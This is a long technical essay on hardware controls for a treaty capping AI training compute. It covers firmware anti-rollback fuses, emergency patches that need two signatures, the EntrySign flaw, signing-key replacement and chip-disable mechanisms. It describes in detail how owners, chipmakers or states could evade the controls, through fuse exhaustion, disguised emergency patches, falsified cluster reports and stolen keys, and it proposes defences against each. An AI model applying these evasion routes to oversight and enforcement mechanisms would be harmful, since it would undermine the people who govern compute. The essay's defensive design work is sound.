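| 128 | 3 | 42 | 3.5 years | 10.5 years |

Caliptra's reference design has 128 fuses for its runtime firmware and another 128 for the list of other programs. CHIPS Alliance recommends 128 steps with three fuses each, which would take 384 fuses, so a chipmaker would have to add fuses, accept fewer steps, or use hardware that handles the duplication separately. The fields for individual programs have only eight steps in the example configuration, which would last eight months at one step a month. Microchip describes an anti-rollback counter with 255 steps, which would last more than 21 years at that rate.

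Monthly increases are a pessimistic assumption for firmware, because the number has to rise only when a release fixes a security flaw. Policies may change more often. The body could save fuses by putting the minimum policy version in licenses and burning a new minimum into the chip only once or twice a year.

A signer could also use up the fuses deliberately. Suppose a chip has 128 steps and its floor is 8. The chipmaker releases ordinary firmware numbered 128, and the chip raises its floor to match. The chip still works, because later releases can also be numbered 128. But the floor can't rise further, so the chip will accept every later release, even those found to be flawed. The rule against stranding chips doesn't prevent this, since the new firmware started successfully.

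The boot ROM should therefore limit how far a floor can rise at once. A limit of one step would be too strict, because a chip stored for a year might need to skip several versions. A ceiling that the two parties raised together each year would be more practical. Caliptra already has a fuse field for the highest version number allowed on its list of other programs, and that field might serve as the ceiling.

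When a Caliptra floor runs out of steps, the chip keeps enforcing the highest value. Firmware already below it stays blocked, but the chip cannot block any newer versions. The body could still require newer firmware through licenses, whose version numbers never run out, as long as the flawed firmware checked the licenses correctly.

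## Emergency security patches that need two signatures

Suppose attackers find a flaw in version 8 of the policy-reading code. They can use a malformed license file to take over a chip before it checks the file's signature, and they are doing this to steal models from data centers. The chipmaker writes a fix in two days, but no chip will load it until the oversight body countersigns. If the body signs without reading the change, the chipmaker could put anything in a file marked urgent, but a month-long review would give the attackers another month to steal models.

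The reference arrangement limits this conflict because its permission table lets the chipmaker patch ordinary firmware alone. Only fixes to the policy-reading code have to wait for a second signature.

### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Google's threat researchers track the average time from a patch's release to the first attack using the flaw it fixes. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a figure of about −7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, about a week before the patch was released. This average exaggerates the danger somewhat, since a few flaws that spies used in secret for months would lower it a lot.

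A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google found an attacker's program that compares popular web software before and after each patch, identifies the likely flaw, then writes and runs an exploit, with no human involved. Riley also describes two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers. Researchers using language models had working exploits within a day of disclosure, and a campaign that hit hundreds of organizations began four days after disclosure.

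Exploits have also become cheap. In one 30-hour run, an OpenAI system produced 948 working exploits for known Linux flaws at a cost of $1.2 million, about $1,270 each, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). Each one lets a user with limited rights take full control of the computer.

All of this evidence comes from ordinary software. Chip firmware is harder to attack, because the code is often secret and an attacker needs the right hardware to test an exploit. But an owner who wants to evade a cluster cap already has the hardware, and can compare two firmware files unless the chipmaker encrypts them. The chipmaker should keep a patch secret until the body has signed it. Otherwise, attackers could study the fix before any chip could load it.

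### The EntrySign flaw

The EntrySign flaw let Google researchers forge AMD microcode updates with a published example key. It affected AMD's server and desktop processors, not its AI accelerators, but it was a flaw in a signature check, and its dates are unusually well documented.

An AMD processor accepts new microcode only if AMD has signed it. To check, the processor reduces AMD's public key and the update to short values, as a hash function would. AMD used CMAC for this, a function designed instead to let two parties who share a secret key confirm that a message came from one of them. Anyone who knows the key can follow the calculation and add a correction that makes two different messages give the same result. Every affected chip had to hold the same key, so Google's team could make a new public key that the processor accepted as AMD's and use it to sign any microcode. The team demonstrated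 this with microcode that made the processor's random number instruction always return 4.

Most of the dates below come from Google's advisory, which Solar Designer (2025) relayed to a security mailing list in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*.

| Date | Event | Days since report |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Google reports the flaw to AMD | 0 |
| 17 December 2024 | AMD gives customers a fix, under embargo | 83 |
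| 21 January 2025 | A Google researcher sees the fix listed on an Asus download page | 118 |
| 3 February 2025 | AMD and Google disclose the flaw | 131 |
| 5 March 2025 | Google publishes full details and tools | 161 |
| 7 April 2025 | AMD adds its newest processors, Zen 5, to the affected list | 194 |
| 10 June 2025 | The server maker MiTAC dates its own advisory | 258 |
| 6 April 2026 | Ubuntu is still preparing support for older releases | 558 |

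Much of the delay came after AMD had a fix. AMD sent it to computer makers, which had to build it into their startup firmware (the BIOS), and then each operator had to install the update and restart. MiTAC Computing published its advisory in its *security center* almost six months after AMD's first release. A complete fix still depended on the computer makers in April 2026, according to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026).

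Other fixes spread slowly too. AMD (2026) lists the fix for a later flaw as released on 2 February for one family of embedded server processors and on 13 April for the next. Operators add further delay. CyberScoop reports that more than 13,000 organizations studied by Verizon took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, and completely fixed only 26% of those on a US government list of flaws under attack. Firmware for AI accelerators usually reaches data centers through the same server makers and operators, so it would probably face similar delays.

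### EntrySign with a second signer

Now suppose AMD had needed a countersignature, and that an oversight body first saw the finished fix on 17 December. If the later events had happened on the same dates, customers would have had this long to install it:

| Length of review | Release to customers | Days before the leak | Days before disclosure | Days before the tools came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
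| None (what happened) | 17 December | 35 | 48 | 78 |
| One day | 18 December | 34 | 47 | 77 |
| One week | 24 December | 28 | 41 | 71 |
| One month | 17 January | 4 | 17 | 47 |

A delay of a day or a week would have made little difference. A month would have used up almost all the time before the leak, although it might also have delayed the leak, which came from a company that had received the fix. The body could also have avoided most of the delay by reviewing drafts during the 83 days AMD spent on the fix, and might then have signed the final version the day it was ready.

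A review would have been riskier for AMD's latest server family, Turin. AMD's bulletin gave April 2025 as the target for the Turin fix, weeks after Google had published its full explanation. Any review at that point would have left those servers exposed for longer to a method anyone could read.

The PaperCut case left even less time for review. If a body had received a finished patch on the day of disclosure, a one-day review would have ended three days before the mass campaign began, a one-week review three days after, and a one-month review almost four weeks after. A body that handles emergencies therefore needs reviewers on call and a target review time of about a day.

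### Flaws that hurt owners and flaws that help them

Speed matters most when the attacker is an outsider, because the owner then wants the patch and will install it quickly. A flaw that lets the owner exceed the cap is different, because the owner will put off the fix until a new license demands it. The longest exposure is then

R + L,

where R is the review time and L is the length of a license. With 6.8-day licenses, a one-day review gives 7.8 days and a one-week review gives 13.8. With three-month licenses, the difference between a day and a week hardly matters.

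EntrySign would have been this second kind of flaw on a treaty chip. AMD noted that an attacker needs administrator rights on the computer, which limits what a stranger can do, but an owner already has those rights.

### Patches that expire

The fastest design lets the chipmaker release a fix to the policy-reading code with only its own signature, but the fix stops working after, for example, 14 days unless the oversight body countersigns it.

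The patch cannot enforce its own expiry, because a malicious one would ignore the date. The chip needs a hardware timer that no firmware can stop. When the timer runs out, it resets the chip, and the boot ROM checks for the second signature. If the signature is missing, the chip could return to the previous version, but attackers would probably know that version's flaw by then. Blocking large-scale work is safer and adds little to the power the oversight body already has through licenses.

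The chipmaker could also release a new "emergency" patch every two weeks and never submit one for review. To prevent this, the chip could accept only one expiring patch for each countersigned version, burning a fuse to record that it has accepted one. A patch for a second flaw in the same two weeks would then need the oversight body's signature. The expiring patch must not raise the minimum version the chip accepts, since that could make the chip reject the last version both parties had signed.

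Even one patch leaves room for abuse. A chipmaker that wanted to help a favored customer could announce a flaw and release a fix that also switched off the cluster cap. If a chip does 10^15 operations a second at full speed and a training run achieves 40% of that, 100,000 chips would do

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 1.2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations

in 14 days. That is half of the 10^26 limit used earlier as an example, from a single emergency.

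Attestation would expose a chipmaker that sent the body a clean patch and the customer a different one, provided that the boot ROM measures the patch before it executes. The body could require every license request during the 14 days to include the hash of the installed patch. If that hash differed from the hash of the patch the body received, the body would demand the source code for the customer's version. The run might already be over by then, so this check would deter abuse more than prevent it.

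### Patches confined to other code

If the chip can guarantee that a patch cannot affect enforcement, nobody needs to review the patch first. The chipmaker's right to sign ordinary firmware without a second signature depends on this guarantee. To provide it, the boot ROM would set memory limits before any ordinary firmware ran, so that the firmware could not write to the policy-reading code, its stored values or the license meter. The limits would have to stay locked until the next restart.

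This works well for a crash in the memory controller or a leak in a video decoder. It would not have worked for EntrySign, because AMD's fix replaced the routine that checks signatures. According to Google's explanation, as relayed by Solar Designer, AMD paired the new routine with an update to a separate security processor, so that the new check was in place before the main cores could load any microcode. On a treaty chip, the chipmaker especially should not be able to change signature-checking code alone.

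Confinement protects the enforcement code but not the information it receives. Suppose ordinary firmware manages the links between chips and reports how many are connected. An urgent "network fix" could make it report one cluster of 20,000 chips as two clusters of 10,000 without changing protected memory. The body should therefore receive the source for confined patches as well, and read it afterward. It could also compare reported cluster sizes with records the firmware does not produce, such as the site's network wiring and power use. If a cluster's reported size halved on the day of a patch but its power use stayed the same, the discrepancy would need an explanation.

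### A standby key at the body

The oversight body could keep a separate key for emergencies, with staff on duty day and night who can use it within hours. Two of three duty officers might have to sign, and the chip would accept the key only on patches marked as emergencies.

With only a few hours, the officers could check that the patch came from the chipmaker and that the flaw was real, but they could not read much code. Their signature would mainly show that someone outside the company knew about the patch and did not object. That has some value, because the chipmaker could no longer act in secret, but it is not a review. An expiry date would improve the design by requiring a full review later.

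The chipmaker could abuse the emergency process by calling every patch urgent until the officers stopped questioning the claim, or a government could pressure an officer who was its citizen. The hardware security module that holds the key should therefore number signatures in order, with no way to skip or repeat a number, and the oversight body should publish the list after the patches are released. If a chip attested to running emergency patch 7 but the published list went from 6 to 8, someone would have hidden a patch. A complete list with 30 emergencies in a year would suggest that the chipmaker was calling routine patches urgent.

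### Advance review and reproducible builds

The body can review faster if it already knows the code. A compiler turns source code into the binary file that the chip runs. The same source often produces slightly different files on different computers, because the compiler records details such as the date or a folder name. In a reproducible build, engineers keep the compiler version, the settings and every other input the same, so that anyone who builds the source gets an identical file.

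The procedure would go like this:

1. The chipmaker deposits the source for version 8, with the compiler and its settings, at a secure site. The body reads all of it before there is any emergency.
2. When someone finds a flaw, the chipmaker sends the lines it has changed and the new binary.
3. The reviewers read the changes and build the new version themselves.
4. They compare the SHA-384 hash of their file with the hash of the chipmaker's, leaving out the signatures. If the two match, the body signs.

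At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 250 hours to read 50,000 lines of policy-reading code, but only 18 minutes to read a 60-line fix. Reviewers would also have to test the fix and work out how it affects the rest of the code, so a day is a more realistic estimate than an hour. The EntrySign fix would have involved several builds, because AMD released separate packages for different processor families.

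Red Hat, a company that distributes Linux, already passes chipmakers' binary files on to its customers without this kind of review. On its page about EntrySign, *CVE-2024-56161*, Red Hat says it has "very limited to no visibility" into such files and is in most cases merely a "release vehicle". An oversight body that countersigned binaries it could not rebuild would be in the same position, even though its signature would be backed by a treaty.

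Matching hashes prove that the binary came from the source, but not that the source is safe. A dishonest compiler would add the same backdoor to both copies, so the body would have to check the compiler too. A chipmaker could also hide a harmful change in an urgent fix, perhaps by making the change look like an ordinary mistake. This would be harder if emergency patches were allowed to change only what the fix requires, because reviewers could reject any line unrelated to the flaw. The body should also keep the source and compiler for every version it signs, so that an investigator could rebuild the file years later, find the line that caused the trouble and ask the chipmaker who wrote it.

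### Suspending the affected function

The body can sign usage policies alone, so it could switch off the flawed part of the chip while it reviews the fix. If the flaw were in the code that joins chips from different buildings into one cluster, a new policy could forbid such clusters for a week. This needs no new code, but the firmware must already have a switch for that function.

Chipmakers already offer temporary measures of this kind. When AMD learned that a random number instruction in its Zen 5 processors could return zero too often while reporting success, it listed software workarounds to use until a microcode patch was ready. The flaw affected only the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction, so programs could still rely on the 64-bit form. In response to EntrySign, Linux developers made the operating system load only microcode whose hash was on an approved list. An owner who controls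 the operating system can remove that check, so a treaty chip would need it in firmware.

A suspension also has to reach the chips, and an owner profiting from the flaw would again wait until the next license to accept it. The oversight body could shorten the wait by issuing only one-day licenses during an emergency, though chips would keep any allowance they already had.

Here the body has more opportunity for abuse than the chipmaker. It could suspend fast links on a chip used mostly in one country and refuse to explain why, saying the flaw had to stay secret. A chipmaker could report an invented flaw in its older chips to get customers to buy new ones. Suspensions should end automatically, perhaps after 30 days, and the body should have to publish the flaw report afterward. If independent researchers could not reproduce the flaw on a real chip, the member states would know that somebody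 had made it up.

### Choosing a design

| Design | Likely time to release | Would it have suited EntrySign? |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring patch | Immediate | Yes, if the body finished its review before the patch expired |
| Confined patch | Immediate | No, because the fix changed the signature check |
| Standby key | Hours | Yes, but with hardly any review |
| Advance review | About a day for a small fix | Yes |
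| Suspension | Hours, plus any delay by the owner | As a stopgap, by blocking new microcode |

Advance review should be the normal method, because it is the only one in which someone outside the chipmaker reads the change before it runs, and a day is fast enough for most flaws. Expiring patches are worth keeping for attacks by outsiders that are already under way. They should not be available for flaws that help owners, because a suspension deals with those without giving the chipmaker temporary control of enforcement. But the chip cannot distinguish between the two kinds of flaw, so in practice a chipmaker that can issue expiring patches can use them for either.

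All five designs share the risk that a fix to a signature check could prevent a chip from loading later fixes. After EntrySign, AMD changed its signature format, and Ubuntu warns that computers with the old BIOS cannot verify the newest microcode. AMD had to choose a last compatible version, from October 2025, as a fallback for those computers. Before releasing anything in the new format, two signers would both have to sign a transitional version that old chips could still verify.

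### Telling the body about an unpatched flaw

To review a fix, the oversight body has to learn about a flaw that can still be exploited on every chip. Intelligence agencies in some member states would want that information, because a state could use the flaw to exceed the cap on its own chips or to steal models from a rival's chips. Aarne and Petrie say it is hard to rule out a firmware flaw that would let one state quickly compromise large numbers of flexHEG devices and gain a huge advantage.

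They also describe a worse possibility, in which a state that has found a way around the rules on its own chips refuses to sign updates for everyone else, so that its rivals' chips stop working when their firmware expires. In a body of nine states that needs six votes, four states could do something similar by delaying an emergency patch while they exploited the flaw. A technical team with standing authority should therefore sign emergency patches without a vote of the members.

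Even if the flaw were kept from the oversight body, the chipmaker's home government might still learn of it, and would then be the only state that knew. Rival states would therefore have good reason to prefer that a mixed team knew too.

The review team should be small. If each person who knows the details has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five reviewers and 33% with 40 officials. Reviewers from different blocs could work together at a secure site, without phones, until the patch was out. All member states would get the details at the same time, on the day the chips could load the fix, so that none had a head start.

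A hint may now be enough for an attacker to find an unpatched flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it concerned, before a public patch was available. The programmer Simon Willison commented that this speed seems incompatible with the way open-source projects keep new flaws secret. The EntrySign leak gave a similar hint. According to TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*, the Asus page included a patch for an "AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability", and little else was known. The flaw stayed mostly secret for another two weeks in early 2025, but an attacker with current AI agents might need much less time to find it.

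This is the main objection to suspending a function, because the policy file names the function. The body could make the file less informative by suspending several functions together, but owners would then lose the use of more functions. It should also not announce that an emergency review has begun or send unusual travel requests to the same three experts each time.

Secrecy makes it harder to hold the body to account, since nobody outside can tell how long it sat on a flaw or who knew. A sealed record would help. When a report arrives, the body publishes

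c = SHA-384(report || r),

where r is a long random number that stops outsiders from guessing the contents. Nobody can read the report from c. Once the fix is out, the body publishes the report and r, and anyone can recalculate c and confirm that the body had that exact report on that date. To avoid revealing that something has happened, the body could publish one value every day and use a blank report on quiet days.

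The sealed record should list everyone who saw the flaw before the fix came out and when they saw it. If a state's data centers began running oversized clusters two days after its delegate read the report, the other members would at least know whom to question first.

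## Replacing a signing key that is stolen, lost or out of date

Even a fast patch process fails if a thief can also sign patches. A data center chip may be in use for five years or more. In that time, someone could steal a signing key, a fire could destroy every copy of it, or mathematicians could break the algorithm it uses. The chip then has to stop accepting the old key and start accepting a new one.

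Working keys are easy to replace because the root key can sign a certificate for a new one. Root keys are harder to replace because the chip stores their hashes permanently.

### Spare keys, revocation fuses and endorsements

One solution is to install spare keys at the factory. In Caliptra, fuses hold a hash of the chipmaker's list of public key hashes. According to CHIPS Alliance, the list has four ECDSA keys, plus either four ML-DSA keys or 32 LMS keys. Each firmware file specifies which keys it uses. A separate group of fuses, the revocation mask, has one bit for each key. Once the bit for key 0 is set, the boot ROM rejects every file signed with key 0, and the chipmaker signs its next release with key 1.

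The chipmaker has to generate all these keys before it makes the first chip, because the hash covers the whole list. It should store the private keys in different places so that a thief cannot take them all in one burglary.

After three revocations, a chip with four keys is on its last one. If the boot ROM let somebody revoke that key too, no firmware would ever pass the check again. If the boot ROM blocked the revocation, the chip would keep starting, but it would accept that key forever, even if a thief had it. The second choice seems better, because the first would give someone a way to disable chips permanently. Chipmakers should also save the spare keys for emergencies, because changing keys every year as a precaution would leave a chip on its last key by the fourth year.

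Caliptra stores only one hash for the owner's keys and has no mask for revoking them, so an oversight body in the owner's place would have no spare key. A chip built for a treaty would need to give the body its own key list and revocation mask, in addition to the chipmaker's.

The chip must also protect the revocation fuses from misuse. OpenTitan requires the creator's startup code to lock access to them before the owner's software runs, because malicious software could otherwise revoke good keys and stop the chip from starting.

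The other method is endorsement, in which the keyholder uses the current key to sign a statement naming the new one. This needs no spare keys and works any number of times. But a keyholder who has lost the key can't do this, and a thief who has stolen it can endorse a key of their own. Endorsement is therefore best for planned replacements.

### The internet's root zone

Two organizations have twice shared the work of changing an internet key this way. The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.com into network addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that nobody can forge the answers. All the signatures trace back to the root zone, the directory at the top of the system.

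IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) names PTI, an affiliate of the nonprofit ICANN, as operator of the key-signing key (KSK). Verisign, an American company, publishes the root zone and operates the zone-signing key (ZSK), which signs the zone's entries. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* explains that PTI uses the KSK at ceremonies about four times a year to sign the ZSKs for a three-month period. Normally three of seven officers must supply credentials to activate the KSK, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*.

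Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, store only the public KSK, much as a chip stores a root key. Whoever controls the KSK can approve a different ZSK, but Verisign cannot use the ZSK to approve a different KSK.

To change the key-signing key (KSK), the operators publish the new key in the DNS root zone, signed by the current one. A resolver trusts the new key after seeing it there, with a valid signature, for 30 days. The new key then takes over the signing, and the operators mark the old one as revoked. Someone who stole the current key would therefore have to advertise a false successor publicly for a month before resolvers trusted it. This waiting period would protect an AI chip much less well, because a hostile owner controls everything the chip sees.

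ICANN planned the first change of the root zone's signing key for October 2017. Shortly before then, resolvers had begun reporting which keys they trusted, and some reported only the old one. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes these reports as unreliable, since some resolvers listed keys the root zone had never used and others gave contradictory answers, perhaps because several machines shared one address. ICANN postponed the change for a year, and the operators used the time to contact software developers and network operators who had not prepared.

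In CircleID's *A closer look at postponing of root zone KSK rollover decision* (2017), Verisign supported the delay and said it saw no urgent security reason to change the key. The change went ahead on 11 October 2018. Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption, well below the threshold for reversing the change. Waiting did little harm because the old key was still safe. If it had been stolen, the operators would have had to choose between changing it immediately, which would have broken some resolvers, and waiting, which would have left everyone exposed.

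The next change also took longer than planned. ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer was ending support for the hardware security modules that held it. ICANN then bought modules from a different company and generated a replacement key in 2024. An oversight body could not abandon a key so easily, because if chips already had the key's hash in their fuses, it would lose one of its few spares on each of those chips.

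The operators published the 2024 key in January 2025, and about 500 days later more than 95% of the resolvers that send reports had adopted it. The new key replaced the old one on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned but had affected some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027.

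The known failures were scattered. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes an administrator whose older Ubuntu servers could no longer look up signed domains, which delayed email. In *ASUS missed the key*, Niiranen (2026) tested a year-old Asus router on which Reddit's main page loaded but its images did not. The router's latest official firmware, dated 31 August 2026, still lacked the new key nearly 20 months after it became public. A third-party version of the firmware for Asus routers had added the key in February.

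Although this is only one user's case, it illustrates a problem for a treaty. ICANN and Verisign did their part on time, but the router failed because its maker had not shipped the new key.

### The 2011 Secure Boot certificates

On PCs, this dependence on the device maker is part of the design. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, the computer maker typically owns the Platform Key, the key at the center of PKfail. Below it are Key Enrollment Keys, one of which may be Microsoft's. Anyone with an enrollment key can update the lists of allowed and forbidden startup software. But a new enrollment key must be signed with the Platform Key, so Microsoft cannot replace its own without the computer maker's approval.

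Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates expired in 2026. According to Notebookcheck, the one for the enrollment key expired on 24 June, one for other companies' startup software on 27 June, and the one that signs the Windows bootloader on 19 October. Microsoft began sending replacements through Windows Update in January. Most PCs were to get them automatically, but Petri's *Microsoft Refreshes Secure Boot Root of Trust Ahead of 2026 Certificate Expirations* warned that some older or specialized devices might need new firmware from the computer maker.

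Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), published in February, said that a PC that missed the change would still start and operate normally. But such a PC no longer receives new entries for the allowed and forbidden lists, so it may keep accepting startup software that Microsoft later finds to be dangerous. It is unclear how many PCs missed the change.

Letting old PCs keep running with expired certificates was sensible, since few people would accept a computer that stopped working for that reason. On a treaty chip, the same choice would let an owner ignore the body's new key and keep the old cap on cluster size. But if the chip stopped working when the key expired, a chipmaker could cause a shutdown by shipping the new key late. The body should therefore be able to change its key without new firmware from the chipmaker, which is a strong reason to install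 the body's spare keys at the factory.

### A stolen chipmaker key

A thief who copies the chipmaker's key 0 can sign ordinary firmware, perhaps a version that steals models, but cannot replace the policy-reading code without the oversight body's signature.

The chipmaker should be able to respond alone by signing new firmware with key 1 and including an order to revoke key 0. This adds no keys beyond those installed at the factory, so the oversight body loses nothing by not being involved. The permission table's rule that both parties must approve a new root key should apply only to keys that were not installed at the factory.

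The chip should also let each key revoke only keys with lower numbers. A thief with key 0 could not then revoke key 1 and lock the chipmaker out. If the thief had key 2, the chipmaker could still revoke it with key 3.

Revoking key 0 also invalidates every file signed with it, including policy-reading code that the body has approved. The chipmaker could re-sign everything except a version of that code it disliked, forcing the body to accept a newer one. To prevent this, the chip should revoke key 0 only after it has started successfully with a full set of files signed with the new key, including policy-reading code that the body has countersigned.

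In Caliptra's file format, the chipmaker and the owner both sign a header that contains the number of the chipmaker's key. Changing the key therefore changes the header, and the owner has to sign again. If a treaty chip copied this format with the oversight body in the owner's role, the body could delay the response to a stolen key. The designer should leave the key number out of the part that the body signs.

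### A stolen body key

The oversight body should be the only party that can move a chip to one of the body's spare keys. If the chipmaker could choose the replacement, it could choose a key of its own and sign whatever licenses it liked. The chipmaker should not be able to revoke the body's keys either, because it could use up all the spares by revoking keys that had never been stolen.

A stolen key is hard to revoke because the revocation has to reach the chip, and an owner who can sign unlimited licenses with the key will not load a file that revokes it.

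The root zone limits this kind of damage by giving each ZSK a short life. The body could do the same by using its root key to certify a new license key every three months. Chips would reject the old license key once its certificate expired. To do this, each chip would need either a secure clock or a clock-cycle counter that keeps its count through restarts. A limit of 1.3 × 10^16 cycles per certificate would stop a chip after about three months of running on forged licenses.

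A thief who has the root key can certify new license keys indefinitely, so no such limit applies. The body would revoke the root key on every chip whose owner cooperated, demand attestation from the other owners, and send inspectors to any site that refused.

### A lost body key

IANA's emergency plan treats loss separately from theft. The KSK would be lost if, for example, all the hardware security modules failed or none of the backups worked. A body that lost one root key could move to a spare, just as it would after a theft. If it lost every root key, including the spares, it could not certify another license key. Once the current certificate expired, chips on 6.8-day licenses would stop large-scale work within about a week, and no one could start them again.

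The chipmaker should not be able to install a new key for the body, even when the body has lost its own. A chipmaker with that power could use it when nothing was lost, and the body's signature would no longer show that the body had approved what was signed.

Making the chipmaker wait until a chip has gone, say, 180 days without a valid license before installing a new key would not solve this. The chip cannot detect whether the oversight body has lost its keys or the owner is throwing the licenses away. An owner working with the chipmaker could leave 20,000 chips idle for six months and run them without limits from then on.

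The body should instead make total loss very unlikely. It could split a recovery key into shares and give one to each of several states. If n states hold shares, recovery takes k of them, and each state has an independent chance p of losing its share, the chance that the body cannot recover the key is

Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = n − k + 1 to n.

With seven states, and a 5% chance each of losing the share and of having it stolen, the results are:

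| Shares needed | Chance of losing too many | Chance that a thief gets enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | less than 0.0001% | 30% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |
| 7 of 7 | 30% | less than 0.0001% |

Recovering certain master material for the root zone requires five of seven share holders, according to BTW Media. That makes sense for volunteers who have no reason to obstruct one another. But states might have such reasons, and under a five-of-seven rule any three could block recovery by withholding their shares. Four of seven seems better for a treaty, provided no single bloc holds four shares.

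### A broken signature algorithm

Spare keys do not help if someone breaks the signing algorithm they share with the main key. The usual remedy is to sign with an old and a new algorithm side by side until everyone has switched. ICANN plans to move the DNS root zone from RSA to ECDSA this way, although RSA is still secure. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) sets aside about two years for keeping both key signing keys in the root zone, mainly because some resolvers depend on manual changes or on their vendors' software releases.

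Extra signatures make DNS answers longer, and ICANN wants to keep nearly all answers below 1,232 bytes, so it will shrink Verisign's RSA key from 2,048 bits to 1,536 during the change. Several commenters objected that this lowers the key's strength from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96. ICANN replied that each ZSK is exposed for only about 110 days, which is too short for a brute-force attack with current capabilities.

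An AI chip has room for longer files, so it can require both an ECDSA signature and a post-quantum signature from the start, as Caliptra does. If someone broke ECDSA, the post-quantum signatures would still keep forgers out, so neither party would have to authorize anything. Neither party should be able to switch off a signature check by declaring its algorithm broken, since the declaration might be false.

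After the first break, though, the chip would depend on a single algorithm. Nobody can add a new one to its boot ROM, and a chip set up for ML-DSA could not simply switch to LMS, because the chipmaker's hash in the fuses covers a list of ML-DSA keys. The two parties should start planning replacement chips at that point. If the second algorithm also failed, anyone could forge either party's signature, and the chip could not tell genuine orders from forged ones.

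## Who can disable a chip and who can restore it

An oversight body could stop large-scale work by declining to sign licenses, and the work would also stop if the body lost its keys. Critics would call declining to sign a kill switch. People also use that term for firmware that expires, a remote command that turns a chip off, and hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. These mechanisms give power to different parties, and only the damage from self-destruction is irreversible.

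### Four ways to stop a chip

A license lapses if the body does not sign the next one. Because licenses are specific to individual chips, the body can let the licenses for one country's chips lapse while renewing another's, and it can reverse a lapse by signing a new license. Other people can also cause a lapse, such as a customs officer who delays the courier carrying licenses to an air-gapped site.

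Firmware expiry works differently, because one signed file serves every chip of its type. In the flexHEG design, each update has an end date, and the device locks down if the approvers have not agreed on a replacement by then. They can restore the device by signing a new update. Expiry is hard to aim at one country, since an owner who is refused the new file can get a copy from someone else. It is easy if the country has its own model of chip, such as the H20, a less advanced processor that Nvidia made for sale in China. In the reference arrangement, only emergency patches that the body has not yet countersigned have an end date.

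A remote disable command is a signed order for a working chip to shut down. Whoever holds the signing key can target specific chips, and only someone who can sign a matching restore order can reverse the command. It works poorly against owners who break the rules, because they can disconnect their chips from the network and never receive it. A law-abiding owner, such as a hospital, would leave its chips online and lose the use of them. A stolen disable key could stop every connected chip in an afternoon, whereas a stolen license key mostly lets the thief keep chips running.

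The one exception is Petrie's scheme, in which each new license has a higher ID than the last. A thief could sign a license with the highest possible ID and trick a chip into loading it, and the chip would then reject every genuine license as out of date. To prevent this, the chip should refuse any ID that jumps too far ahead.

The permission table gives nobody a disable command. But the chipmaker can sign ordinary firmware without a second signature, so it could add a disable command to a routine update, and owners might install it without knowing. They could return to the previous version only if the chip had not yet raised the minimum firmware version it accepts.

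Destruction after tampering needs no signature. flexHEG's designers keep the tamper detector separate to prevent remote triggering, so even a unanimous vote of the approvers could not set it off. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that enclosures similar to flexHEG's have protected cryptographic processors for more than 20 years.

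A saboteur inside the data center could disable chips by setting off their detectors. If the detectors reacted to heat or voltage, an intruder who took over the building's cooling system might also be able to set them off remotely. False alarms would have the same effect. If one device in 10,000 had a false alarm each year, a site with 100,000 devices would lose ten a year.

| Mechanism | Who can cause it | Can someone aim it at one country? | Who can reverse it |
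|---|---|---|---|
| License lapse | The body, by not signing | Yes, because each license names a chip | The body, with a new license |
| Firmware expiry | Enough approvers to block both an update and an extension | Only if the country has its own model of chip | The approvers, with an update or extension |
| Remote disable command | Whoever holds the key for it | Yes | Whoever can sign a restore order, if the chip accepts one |
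| Destruction after tampering | Anyone who can reach or disturb the device | Only by getting at the devices there | Nobody |

### Update lifetimes and the hostage problem

Aarne and Petrie give three months as an example of how long an update might last, but each update would set its own lifetime. The first versions might last only a month, so that approvers could fix bugs quickly. Lifetimes could get longer as the firmware became more stable, and shorter again if AI began to change so fast that the rules needed frequent revision.

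If all the approvers must sign each update and nothing else can keep the chips running, any one of them can threaten to shut down everybody's chips unless the others make concessions. They can do this each time an update is about to expire, which happens four times a year if updates last three months and twelve times if they last one month.

A threat to shut down every state's chips is most believable from the state that would lose the least. Suppose three approving states have 60,000, 35,000 and 5,000 chips. The third would lose only 5,000 chips in a shutdown, and it might accept that loss to stop the other two.

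This is why Aarne and Petrie would let a fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version. With five approvers and a majority rule, the devices would stop only if at least three refused. Requiring fewer approvals would make it harder to force a shutdown but easier to extend the version secretly.

Extensions also change who gains from a deadlock, and no signing threshold is neutral between cautious states and permissive ones. Without extensions, a state that wants AI development to slow down can stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Easy extensions keep the old rules in force, which favors a state that wants no new restrictions. That state can veto every stricter update, and the others must then either extend the old rules or shut down their own chips.

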